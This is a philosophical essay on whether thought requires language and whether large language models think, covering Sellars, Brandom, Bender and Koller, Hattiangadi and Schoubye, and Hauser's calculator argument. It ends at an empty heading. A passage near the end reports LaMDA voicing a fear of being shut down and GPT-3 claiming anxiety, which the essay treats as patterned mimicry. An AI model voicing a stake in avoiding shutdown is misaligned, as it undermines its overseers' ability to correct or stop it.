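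Kee (2018), in *Phenomenology and Ontology of Language and Expression*, takes Merleau-Ponty to hold that no thought or meaning exists independently of its expression. Writers, for instance, often write in order to think, not to report the results. On this reading, people can still think silently, but only by using meanings that they or others have established through earlier acts of expression. Merleau-Ponty called speech that creates meaning "speaking speech" and speech that relies on existing meanings "spoken speech". Kee argues that all speech has both aspects.

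Walsh, in *The Sound of Silence*, gives inner experience a larger role. He argues that an experience of thinking comes before the words and already has some meaning, though not a fully definite one. He compares this to dancing. A dancer who starts a pirouette and cannot finish it has not performed one, but the dancer was still dancing, and the movement was heading towards something in particular. In the same way, a person may have been thinking without having completed a thought.

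Merleau-Ponty's account of vision supports the comparison. Someone looking down a garden path may mistake a patch of sunlight for a flat stone until they move closer. Moving closer doesn't create what is on the path, but the person can't get a definite view of it otherwise. Walsh thinks words do something similar for thought. They express thought because some words fit the silent experience and others don't. They also accomplish thought, because they turn that experience into something definite that other people can share. These claims are compatible because "thought" means an activity in the first and its result in the second.

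Other commentators describe what comes before speech as a "vague fever", a feeling with no content that goes away once the words come. Walsh replies that such a feeling couldn't explain why one word seems right and another wrong. This reply isn't conclusive, because a particular thing can relieve a feeling that isn't about it, as scratching relieves an itch. But people looking for a word can usually rule out many things they don't mean, and having an itch involves nothing similar. According to *The Problem of Speech in Merleau-Ponty* (2025), Merleau-Ponty himself eventually criticised his 1945 book's account of a silent self beneath language as too subjective.

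### How much thinking needs words

The expression view has a strong form, that all thought needs language, and a weak form, that people complete some of their thoughts only by putting them into words.

The infants Wynn studied, and animals that solve problems, are a serious difficulty for the strong form. Someone who holds it has to deny that these infants and animals are thinking, which starts to look like a decision about how to use the word. The strong form would also face a difficulty if people who lose their language through brain damage can still reason.

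The weak form allows that babies think, that people searching for a word have something in mind, and that thoughts often contain more than the sentences that express them. It claims only that some thoughts are incomplete before the words come. Vygotsky's view is of this kind, and so is Merleau-Ponty's if Walsh has read him correctly.

Fraissler defends an intermediate position, on which reasoning needs language but some other kinds of thinking do not. On his account, reasoning means following rules, and there must be a difference between following a rule and merely seeming to oneself to follow it. He uses Wittgenstein's case against a purely private language to argue that a thinker with no public language has nothing that could provide this difference. He considers and rejects mental images, mental maps and an inner code as alternatives. Someone who thinks that a chimpanzee can reason about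 how to get a banana could object that success or failure in getting it is enough of a standard.

Examples don't easily settle the matter. Suppose a woman writes to complain about a delayed refund and realises by the third draft that what really bothers her is how the company spoke to her. A supporter of the weak form will say that she formed that thought by writing. A supporter of the translation view can say that she had the thought all along and discovered it, or that it came to her a moment before she wrote it down. She probably can't tell from memory which account is right. The weak form seems to me the more natural description of much writing and argument, but that doesn't refute the translation view.

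Even the strong form makes language only a necessary condition for thought, so it doesn't imply that everything that produces language thinks.

### Three senses of "express"

People on both sides say that language expresses thought, but "express" has several meanings. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars separated three of them in 1969, and Dorit Bar-On has developed the distinction since.

In the semantic sense, a sentence expresses the proposition it states. Bar-On, in *Expression and Meaning*, gives the example of "It is raining" and the German "Es regnet", which express the same proposition. In the causal sense, an utterance or other behaviour expresses the state of mind that produced it, as a trembling voice expresses nervousness even when the speaker would rather hide it. In the action sense, a person expresses a state of mind by doing something. People can express joy at seeing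 a friend by hugging them or by saying "It's so great to see you."

These can occur separately. A hug expresses joy but doesn't express a proposition. A man's face may express determination when he himself hasn't expressed any, because he wasn't trying to tell anyone anything. An actor who says "It is raining" on a dry stage utters a sentence that expresses a proposition, but the actor neither has nor expresses the belief that it is raining.

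Suppose Ana looks out of the window and tells her brother, "It is raining." Her sentence expresses the proposition that it is raining. Her belief that it is raining led her to speak, so the utterance also expresses that belief in the causal sense. Ana herself also expresses the belief by telling her brother.

If a machine prints the same sentence, the sentence expresses the same proposition, because the rules of English don't depend on who or what produced the words. The German logician Gottlob Frege called propositions "thoughts". In his sense the printed sentence expresses a thought, but it doesn't follow that the machine had that thought.

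Whether the sentence expresses anything in the causal sense depends on what happened inside the machine. A rain gauge attached to a printer might print the sentence because a sensor got wet. The printout then shows the state of the sensor, but few people would call that state a belief. A language model prints the sentence because of the vectors and probabilities it has computed from the preceding text. The sentence can express a thought in this sense only if some of those internal states are thoughts. Reading the sentence more carefully won't reveal whether any are, so somebody has to examine the machine.

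The action sense is the most demanding, because it requires somebody who acts. Bar-On says that a person, not a sentence, expresses a belief in this sense. An engineer might use the rain gauge to inform the public about the weather, but the gauge isn't telling anyone anything. When Bender and her colleagues object that a language model's text has no speaker trying to communicate, they deny that the model expresses anything in the action sense. They could be right about that even if the model had internal states that deserved to be called thoughts.

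*Meaning as Functional Classification* (Sellars, 1974) describes thinking out loud, in which a person spontaneously says "It is raining" without trying to inform anybody. Such speech isn't an action in the way that telling somebody something is. Sellars argues that philosophers who treat all speech as deliberate action are easily led to the translation view. Most thoughts aren't actions, since nobody decides to notice the rain. If all speech were action, these thoughts would have to be something other than speech, and language would look like only a tool for reporting them.

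Sellars therefore tries a deliberately simplified model in which thinking that it is raining just is saying so candidly, or being about to say so. In this model, children start by thinking everything out loud and later acquire something like a switch that lets them keep quiet. Sellars doesn't regard this as an adequate theory of thinking, and he accepts that people have inner thoughts that cause what they say. But he holds that people understand those thoughts by analogy with speech, so speech comes first in the order of explanation.

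In this model, a child begins by making noises that sound like "This is a book". The child counts as saying it only after learning to use the words, which includes responding to books, drawing conclusions and avoiding contradictions. Locke thought that a parrot's sounds fall short of language because there are no ideas behind them, whereas Sellars thought it was because the parrot cannot use them in these ways.

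## What the expression view implies for language models

Unlike Sellars's parrot, a language model can usually draw conclusions and avoid contradictions, at least in the sense that it produces the right sentences. Someone who accepts Sellars's account can therefore argue that models think:

1. Having propositional thoughts, such as the thought that it is raining, consists in being able to use sentences competently.
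2. Language models use sentences competently.
3. Therefore, language models have propositional thoughts.

The claim covers only propositional thoughts, which are thoughts that something is the case. Sensations, moods and mental images are not thoughts of this kind, so whether a model has them does not affect the argument.

The expression view alone doesn't support the first premise, because even the strong form of the view implies only that language is necessary for thought, not that it is sufficient. But the view removes one objection to the claim that language models think, which is that language is only a code for thoughts that form elsewhere.

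A lot also depends on what "competently" means. It can mean producing sentences that follow from others and fit with them, or being answerable for what one has said. Defenders of models tend to rely on the first meaning and critics on the second, and both sides draw on Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who developed Sellars's ideas.

### Words and their inferential links

In *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, Brandom (2025) explains the content of a sentence by its role as a premise and a conclusion, a view called inferentialism. For example, "It is raining" supports "The streets are wet", and "There isn't a cloud in the sky" counts against "It is raining". On this view, someone who has mastered enough of these connections knows what the sentence means.

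Numerals on a calculator have very few inferential connections. Someone who says that there are twelve eggs in the fridge can conclude that she has enough to fill two boxes of six, and that thirteen guests cannot have one each. A calculator can get from "7 + 5" to "12" and then to other numerals, but never to a conclusion about eggs, boxes or guests. A language model can produce all of these conclusions. An inferentialist can therefore agree that both only compute functions, but reject the calculator argument's claim that a model has nothing relevant to thinking that a calculator lacks, because the model's function captures much more of the use of language.

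A model that receives only text does not fully meet Sellars's requirements, because the child in his example had to respond to books as well as talk about them. Many current models also accept images, which brings them closer to meeting those requirements.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's theory to models, covering inference, which expressions can replace one another, and how words like "it" pick up their meaning from earlier words. They think the theory explains models better than distributional semantics does, which identifies a word's meaning with the contexts it appears in. They like Brandom's theory partly because it treats the content of language as more basic than the content of minds, which lets them stay neutral about whether models have mental contents. If they are right, a model's sentences have meaning, but whether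 the model has thoughts is still open.

Brandom distinguishes sentience, the kind of awareness that animals have, from sapience, the grasp of concepts. In *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (2026), Sambrotta cites Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) for the proposal that sapience can exist without sentience. If it can, a model could have propositional thoughts without feeling anything. Sambrotta rejects the proposal for current models, for reasons concerning assertion.

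Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend models with a related theory, conceptual role semantics, which holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to a thinker's other concepts. According to Millière and Buckner, Piantadosi and Hill point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither clearly refers to anything in the world. People used their concepts when they wrote the texts that models learn from, so the texts contain evidence of how those concepts fit together. A model could learn this without seeing or touching anything.

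The examples show only that some concepts don't need a referent, and Piantadosi and Hill need a stronger claim. People understand "perpetual motion machine" through "machine" and "motion", and they have encountered plenty of machines. Millière and Buckner add that Ned Block's influential version of the theory also required links to perception and action. They also mention an older problem. If a concept's meaning depends on its links to all the others, changing any belief could change the meaning of every word.

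In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye attack the theory where it looks most plausible, with the word "and". They describe the word's role in two rules. One may infer a conjunction from its two statements, and either statement from the conjunction. They grant, for the sake of argument, that models conform to these rules. But an AND-gate, an electronic component that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, has the same structure, and so could an arrangement of switches and a lamp. The pattern amounts to the concept of conjunction only if "and" connects propositions, and they argue on other grounds that a model's outputs don't express any.

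This argument works well against a single word with a very simple role. It works less clearly against a whole vocabulary, in which "and" connects sentences about bats, mammals and windows that also have hundreds of other links to one another. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that even a rich pattern of links has many possible interpretations, while an inferentialist will say that a rich enough pattern leaves nothing to interpret. They disagree about whether meaning requires a relation to things in the world, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge that they assume it does.

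### What training on language makes possible

The philosopher Daniel Dennett speculated in 1996 that minds with language may be so different from minds without it that calling both "minds" is a mistake. In *Language and Thought: The View from LLMs* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild treats the development of AI as an unplanned test of this idea. He observes that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language.

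Rothschild asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the low side and might fall off. It didn't consider that a roll standing on its end would probably stay put, but its answer combined facts about tables, rolls and gravity. Rothschild contrasts this with an imaginary "fluent idiot", a program that writes good English but cannot reason. Asked why American states have different birds as mascots, the fluent idiot replies that birds build nests in many states. A program that had mastered only grammar and staying on topic would give only this second kind of answer.

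AI systems trained without language had also done impressive things, but each in a narrow area. A game-playing program needed hundreds of hours of practice on a particular video game, while a person can use general knowledge to pick up a new game quickly. No system that learned only from video could continue a video as sensibly as a language model continues a text.

Rothschild attributes the difference to how little data language needs. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits. A poor-quality fifteen-second video of the theft takes about 12 million, most of which record things like the colour of the thief's coat. A system that predicts text can work directly with the facts people care about, whereas a system that predicts video must first find them among irrelevant details.

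He says a system with no language training would prove him wrong if it could continue videos in a way that required strong reasoning about causes, people and numbers, or if it could learn new games as fast as people do. In a 2026 note, he accepts that world models such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 would now need discussion, but doubts that they would change the basic argument.

The comparison is confounded because a system trained on text receives an enormous amount of information about the world along with the language, and Rothschild admits that the two cannot be separated. The texts also contain distinctions that people have already worked out, so a critic who holds the statistical version of the calculator argument can say that models show how much thinking people have recorded in writing.

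Rothschild also uses "reason" in a deliberately thin sense, asking only whether a system draws reasonable inferences "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out" and setting aside whether it has the mental states that accompany reasoning in people. His argument supports the claim that language is a good medium for inference, and it challenges Fodor's view that nobody could learn to reason in a public language without an inner one. It doesn't establish that producing inferences in language is thinking.

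### Communicative intent

Critics of models also hold that language expresses thought, and they conclude that a system with no thoughts has nothing to express. Bender and Koller made the best-known argument of this kind in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as a relation between a piece of language and the purpose someone uses it for. These purposes usually concern something outside language, as when someone asks a colleague to open a window. They argued that a system given only the form of language cannot learn this relation, because the purposes are missing from its data.

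They illustrated this with a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. The octopus knows nothing about the islands, but it learns from the signals how one person tends to reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other person is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to offer.

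Current chatbots can give sensible answers to such requests, so if the octopus stands for a language model, the prediction that it would fail was poor. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, notice a risk for critics. Many older arguments against AI assumed that a machine without understanding would write badly. If that is right, a machine that writes well must understand. A critic can drop this assumption and still claim that models lack meaning in principle, but must then support the claim with evidence other than what models write.

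Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models don't have these intentions.

Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and would naturally hear her sentence as true. Yet most people would judge that what she said was false, so her intention seems to have settled what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye find the same pattern in pronouns and in words like "tall", and then extend it to all words. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about part of a car in British English. Even an ordinary sentence therefore has a definite meaning only if something settles which conventions the speaker is following.

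On the expression view, speakers don't have to think consciously about conventions, because the attitudes can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and her intention consists in one of these concepts explaining why she spoke.

They give several reasons to think that models lack even implicit attitudes:

- Tokenizers divide text into frequent strings, which often don't match units of meaning.
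- A model represents "bat" with the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it records that its vectors stand for words.
- Training rewards the prediction of tokens, so any beliefs a model has are about tokens.

The second reason is true only of the vector a model starts with, because attention then adjusts that vector to the context. If the adjusted vectors determine what the model writes, they do something close to what Sita's two concepts do. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* treats directions in this vector space as the basis of a kind of conceptual understanding. The fourth reason comes close to the redescription fallacy, since it infers a limit on what a system can represent from what it was trained to do.

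Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations. But the same seems true of patterns of activity in Sita's brain. Something must make one of her concepts a concept of flying mammals, and if it is her contact with bats, the argument relies again on Bender and Koller's point about the world outside language.

Even if the argument succeeds, it is only indirectly relevant to whether models think. One of its premises is that models lack the relevant beliefs and intentions, and its conclusion is that their outputs lack meaning. Someone asking whether models have thoughts would need to settle that premise first, and would learn nothing more about thinking from the conclusion.

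People learn things from chatbots, which seems odd if the outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare these outputs to the trail of an ant that happens to trace an English sentence in the sand. A passer-by can't help reading it, and so pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result "ersatz meaning". When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, the reader interprets the sentence in whatever way makes it relevant and likely to be true. But the comparison leaves out the chatbot's reliability, which needs an explanation. The chatbot will answer the next question too, whereas the ant's next trail will almost certainly be nonsense.

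### Borrowed meaning

Some defenders agree that models have no contact with the things they write about, but deny that this matters, since speakers can borrow names from one another. In a case that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because the proof was Gödel's. But it is still about Peano, since she got the name from people who use it to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can pick up names in the same way, because the words in its training texts have "histories of meaningful use".

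Saul Kripke, whose theory of names inspired this argument, added that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If he named his pet aardvark "Napoleon" after hearing the name, he would not be using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention must be very slight, since most speakers have never thought about it, and that they see no clear argument that models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that no one could work out which kind of bat was meant from a general intention to speak like everyone else.

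Others try to do without the intention. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design takes its place, because engineers build models to use words as the training texts use them. Green doubts this in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, because a training text may record someone pointing at a beach ball and calling it red, or apologising to a friend, and it is far from obvious that a model uses those words in the same way. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement altogether and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference.

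Cappelen and Dever (2021) propose that a name refers to the main source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people share the name "Muhammad". If most of the training data for that name concerned a famous boxer, a chatbot telling a bank customer called Muhammad his credit score would, on this proposal, be referring to the boxer. Green considers a similar case, in which some texts use "Aristotle" for the philosopher and others for the shipping magnate Onassis. He treats the name as ambiguous, and thinks the surrounding text often settles the reference. Where it doesn't, there may be no fact about which man the name refers to, but people's speech is also sometimes ambiguous without their noticing.

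Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare language models to devices that copy text. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, even though the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald recognise that models also write new sentences, but suggest that these get their meaning from the human texts the models were trained on, partly because training makes models sensitive to whether a text is intelligible.

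Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy has meaning only if the copying preserves the original's meaning. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the grammar of English but completely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical properties as English texts, a model would learn the same parameters and produce the same outputs. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. This is a neat test, but it requires the community's members to write "Rain makes the streets wet" as often as English speakers do, and to reason from it in the same ways, while meaning something else. An inferentialist would deny that the meaning could differ if the reasoning were the same.

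If any of these defences succeeds, a model's words can refer to real people and things. That alone would not show that the model thinks, because the names in a book's index also refer to real people and things, and an index does not think.

### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald noticed a difficulty for their own view, which they call the novel reference problem. As Millière and Buckner explain, a model can apparently draw a picture with keyboard characters and make up a name for part of the picture. Nobody in the training data used that name for that part, so the model has no existing reference to borrow.

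Lederman and Mahowald respond that models may have intentions. They adopt interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most workable way to explain its behaviour. Pepp suggests a less demanding answer, that a model might have a primitive ability to have a particular object in mind without having full beliefs or intentions about it.

This bears more on whether models think than the rest of the debate about reference does. A theory that compared models to photocopiers ends up attributing intentions to them, and having an object in mind sounds like a simple kind of thought. But the conclusion depends on the explanation being right. The model may just be continuing a common pattern, in which people draw diagrams and label the parts, with a new label. A defender would want to see whether it keeps using the name correctly when the picture changes,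 for instance when a user deletes the part or asks for a second one. Even if it does, someone who rejects interpretationism could accept the explanation as useful without accepting that the model has intentions.

### Saying something and standing behind it

Green offers a more direct reason to think that models' words have meaning. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished several acts involved in speaking. Someone who doesn't know Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka" while knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. Austin called this a phatic act. If the speaker also knows that the sentence means "The dog barks", it is a locutionary act. If the speaker commits to the sentence's truth, for example by claiming that the dog barks, it is an illocutionary act.

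Words keep their ordinary meaning even in a phatic act. The person who doesn't know Swahili may say something true without knowing what it is. Dust that happens to settle into the same letters has no meaning, because grammar had no part in arranging it. There is strong evidence that models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and produce real words with their usual meanings. He thinks Bender and her colleagues were wrong to infer from a model's lack of communicative intent that its text has no meaning.

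Green leaves open whether models understand what they say or can perform the other two acts. In his own example, a person repeats a Swahili sentence meaning "the dog barks" without understanding it. That person isn't thereby thinking that the dog barks, so a model's producing a sentence doesn't by itself show that it is thinking.

Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, argues that debates about reference also leave out factuality, since a model may refer successfully and still produce a false or unstable statement. Like Sambrotta, Poibeau turns to Brandom's account of assertion. On that account, a person who makes a claim takes on a commitment that others can challenge (Brandom 2018). To understand the claim is to know what it commits the speaker to, what would justify it and what it rules out. If Ana says it is raining and her brother points out that the water comes from a neighbour's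 sprinkler, she has to defend her claim or take it back.

Sambrotta argues that models only simulate assertion because they take on no such commitments. Models give reasons and withdraw statements when a user objects, but in Sambrotta's view this only matches how people behave. Following a rule requires more than behaving in accordance with it. A planet moves in accordance with an equation but does not follow it as a rule, because the planet cannot make a mistake in applying it.

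One might object that post-training gives models something like rules, because people mark some responses as better than others. Arai and Tsugawa see these judgments as a source of norms. Sambrotta replies that adults who correct a child treat the child as having made a claim and being responsible for it, while training only adjusts a model to fit new statistics. But on Brandom's account, people have commitments because they hold one another to what they say. There is no obvious reason they could not begin to hold a model to its statements too, and it is unclear whether anything inside the model would have to change when they did.

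Sambrotta also rejects two compromises, which compare chatbots to press officers and to small children. A press officer can assert something on a company's behalf, but a typical chatbot has no identifiable person or body that stands behind each statement. Small children have partly learned how to make assertions, but Sambrotta thinks models respond to a different kind of norm altogether. He finds it more helpful to say that users make believe that a responsible speaker produced the outputs. The title of Belshaw's post, *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, sums up an intermediate position that the post attributes to the philosopher Pete Wolfendale.

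*From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) applies Brandom's standard to a short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad listed the commitments in the answer, pressed the model to use more moral vocabulary, and then told it to assume a finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it didn't clearly take responsibility for withdrawing anything. The test covered only one conversation with one model, and many people also change their position without admitting it.

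If a language model cannot assert anything, whether it can still have beliefs depends on how assertion is related to belief. Brandom identifies the beliefs people sincerely express with the commitments they take on in making claims, so for a strict follower, a system that cannot have commitments cannot have beliefs. On other accounts, someone can believe something without asserting it, as when a man notices that it is raining and tells nobody. If beliefs are inner states, as Fodor held, a model might have them without being able to assert anything.

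### Living speech and repeated speech

In *Algorithms, Language, and Poetry*, Trotta and Turillazzi Fornés (2026) base another criticism on Merleau-Ponty's contrast between speech that creates meaning and speech that relies on existing meanings. They argue that formal logic and language models both depend on a living power of expression that neither can fully capture. In their view, engineers still treated language as a set of patterns to optimise when they moved from explicit rules to neural networks. Trotta and Turillazzi Fornés worry most that people will come to see their own speech this way. They don't say outright whether models think.

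Durt and colleagues apply a similar idea more directly to models. A person who begins a sentence may know only vaguely where it is going. Each word makes some continuations possible and rules out others, so the meaning takes shape as the person speaks. They compare a language to a glove that earlier hands have shaped and that each speaker puts on. In this comparison, when a model writes, the glove moves without a hand inside it.

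When asked whether it had had any strange experiences during the Covid pandemic, GPT-3, an early language model, replied that it had felt more anxious and had intrusive thoughts about the virus. Google's LaMDA told an engineer that it had a deep fear of being shut down, and the engineer came to believe that it was sentient. Durt and colleagues point out that a computer afraid of being switched off is a cliché, familiar from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A model can reproduce such talk from patterns in human writing, so first-person reports of this kind are weak evidence that it experiences anything.

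Durt and colleagues' account of speaking doesn't by itself separate people from models. When a model generates text, too, each word limits what can come next, and the model can start writing before a complete sentence exists. Durt and colleagues also accept that models can combine old patterns in ways that make new sense, and that much human speech is unoriginal.

The remaining difference is the experience a person is trying to put into words. This difference makes the criticism convincing for some kinds of expression. A condolence letter may consist entirely of stock phrases and still express grief, because the writer is grieving. It is less clear that a person must have a similar experience to think that twelve eggs will fill two boxes. To extend the criticism to such thoughts, a critic would have to show that all thinking involves conscious experience.

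## Whether a pocket calculator thinks

The calculator argument takes it for granted that calculators do not think. In 1991 the philosopher Larry Hauser argued that his pocket calculator, which he called Cal, does:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore, Cal thinks.

Most people would accept both premises if they didn't know the conclusion. Someone who works out a restaurant bill in her head is thinking, and everybody says that calculators add and multiply. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) contains Hauser's paper, a reply by the computer scientist William Rapaport, and Hauser's response.

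The obvious objection is that "calculates" means one thing for people and another for Cal, because Cal's performance lacks something that real calculation requires. Hauser considered four things it might lack: consciousness, autonomy, intentionality (being about something) and unity. For each, he considered a test of thinking unacceptable if applying it to people as strictly as to machines would imply that people don't think or that nobody can tell whether they do.

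### What Cal might be missing

One objection is that Cal doesn't really calculate because there is nothing it is like to be Cal. Hauser replied that nobody can check this for other people either. Since people don't seriously doubt that their colleagues think, he argued, they can't be using consciousness to decide. This reply seems inadequate, because people might recognise thinking by behaviour even if thinking requires consciousness, just as a jeweller may recognise gold by its colour and weight even though its atoms are what make it gold. People also have some reason to believe that creatures with brains like theirs are conscious, and Cal has no brain.

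The objection from autonomy is that Cal can do only what people built it to do. Hauser asked how anyone knows that people are different. If the evidence is the feeling of choosing freely, the objection depends on consciousness again, and without that evidence people may not know that they are free. Rapaport agreed, and added that people are also limited by how they are made. Calculators also do things that nobody deliberately built in. On many of them, entering a number, pressing "×" and then pressing "=" repeatedly raises the number to higher powers, which the manual often doesn't mention.

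Hauser took the objection from intentionality more seriously. He thought Searle's version amounted to the consciousness objection, because Searle allows no outward sign of whether symbols mean anything to a machine. He preferred Dretske's version, which requires causal links between signs and things, but thought it demanded too much. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, used many words in her books for things she could neither see nor hear. If words get their meaning from perceptual contact, many of those words meant little or nothing to her, which Hauser considered absurd. Rapaport pointed out that Keller did have some contact with things through touch.

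Numbers are a harder case for Dretske because nobody perceives the number two. He could require that anyone who means two by "2" be able to count pairs of things. But a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her own breaths, so the things counted needn't be outside the thinker. Hauser claimed that Cal does something similar when it counts key presses and repetitions of its own internal steps. Rapaport doubted that a pocket calculator can do this but thought Cal had enough intentionality anyway, because it links the numerals on its buttons and display to internal states that serve as numbers. If so, printing letters on the keys, as Dretske imagined, wouldn't stop Cal from adding, since its internal states would stay the same. A critic can still ask what makes those states stand for numbers, and Rapaport conceded that they might just be more numerals.

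The remaining objection is that calculating counts as thinking only in something that has many connected mental abilities. This requirement excludes Cal but not Keller. Hauser replied that if he programmed his laptop, Sparky, to emulate Cal, the two machines would get the same results by the same steps. It would be odd to say that Sparky was calculating and Cal was not, merely because Sparky could also run other programs. Hauser added that a person who followed Cal's procedure by hand would be calculating. Anyone who insists on further abilities therefore has to say which ones calculation requires, and why.

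### One ability or many

Rapaport first thought Hauser's paper was obviously wrong, but his colleagues persuaded him that it was right. He explained both reactions by distinguishing minimal thinking, which is having at least one mental ability, from maximal thinking, which is having all or most of them. He roughly equated maximal thinking with being able to pass Turing's test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person.

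On the minimal reading, Rapaport accepts Hauser's argument but finds it unexciting. He compares it to the claim that thermostats have beliefs, which he also accepts in a very weak sense of "belief". On the maximal reading, the premise that calculating is thinking is false. Cal has no other abilities for its calculating to connect with. It also lacks a theory of arithmetic, since it doesn't know what adding is, can't set itself a problem and can't interpret its own answers. Sparky is little better, because its word processor and calculator program aren't connected, and processing words may not be a mental ability at all.

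Rapaport also asked how little a device could do and still think minimally. He imagined a calculator that can only add, then one that can only add 2 and 3, then a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, and finally a sheet of paper that reads "2 + 3 = 5". Somewhere in this series, the word "thinks" stops applying. Rapaport tentatively suggested that the boundary lies between devices that carry out a process and texts that only record a result. The device that adds only 2 and 3 would still count as thinking, which some readers will regard as a reason to reject the minimal sense of thinking.

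In his rejoinder, "The Sense of 'Thinking'", Hauser denied that his conclusion was unexciting. Searle and Dretske both say that calculators have no mental abilities, and Descartes said the same about animals, so all three were wrong if Cal has even one.

Hauser also denied that "thinks" has two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a drinking glass, but both contain water in the same sense. Hauser's cat knew where her food bowl was and often wanted to go out, but she couldn't have passed Turing's test. If only maximal thinking were real thinking, she wouldn't have counted as thinking. Rapaport had himself written of degrees of thinking, with people near one end of a scale and calculators near the other, and Hauser took this to imply that the word has one sense that applies in different degrees. He added, quoting Searle, that the burden of proof is on whoever claims that a word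 is ambiguous.

Hauser is probably right that Rapaport didn't establish an ambiguity. But a word with only one sense can still have a threshold. A man with one pound has some money but isn't rich. If "thinks" works like "rich", Cal could have a mental ability without being a thinker. Mary Jane could still be one, because she saw, wanted and remembered things, and these abilities worked together.

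In his later Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Artificial Intelligence*, Hauser separates whether machines can think at all from whether they can think as well as people. He argues that isolated abilities can be genuine intelligence, as in savants, who have one remarkable skill and severe limitations elsewhere. The comparison gives little support to the claim that Cal thinks, because savants also see, want and remember.

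### Why a calculator might not even add

Hauser and Rapaport agree that Cal calculates. An argument in the American philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein gives a reason to doubt even that.

Kripke invented a rival to addition called "quus". In the version used in *Can Calculators Add?* (Goff, 2021), quus gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 100 and otherwise gives 5. The paper uses the example of a calculator that can handle only numbers below 100, so its answers fit both plus and quus.

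| Sum entered | Result by plus | Result by quus | What the calculator shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 + 27 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 99 + 99 | 198 | 198 | 198 |
| 150 + 20 | 170 | 5 | Nothing, because it cannot accept 150 |

The whole numbers from 0 to 99 can be paired in 10,000 ways. Someone could test every pair without finding out whether the calculator was adding or "quadding", and Goff concludes that there is no fact of the matter. A better calculator would have the same problem, because every machine has some largest number it can handle, and a rival rule can start to differ from addition just beyond that number.

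Kripke's own example was about a person. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic tells her that the right answer is 5, because she has always used "plus" to mean a rule that gives 5 for numbers that large. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic wants to know what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, and isn't accusing her of poor arithmetic or a bad memory. Kripke called the sceptic's claim wild, but he argued that nothing in her past behaviour or her mind refutes it.

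Alex Popescu, commenting on Goff's post, objected that people know how calculators work, not only what they display, and that the mechanism shows that they add. For instance, a circuit that adds column by column and carries has no part that checks whether a number has reached 100.

*Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Feser, 2013) sets out Kripke's answer to this. Suppose a larger calculator displays 5 for a very large sum. It might be a broken adding machine or a working quadding machine, depending on which program it is meant to run, which was the original question. The programmer could say what she intended, but then the sceptic will ask what she meant by "plus". Jeff Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012) describes this as an attack on functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a running program. Kripke attacked the idea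 that a physical computer embodies an abstract program, which many people consider the strongest part of functionalism.

Still, the mechanism seems to give some reason to say that a column-by-column calculator adds, because an engineer would have to install a part that detects large numbers to make it quadd. A defender of Kripke can reply that this is a claim about how to extend the machine, and that the existing machine, which runs out of columns, doesn't settle which extension would be right.

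### Ross on machines and brains

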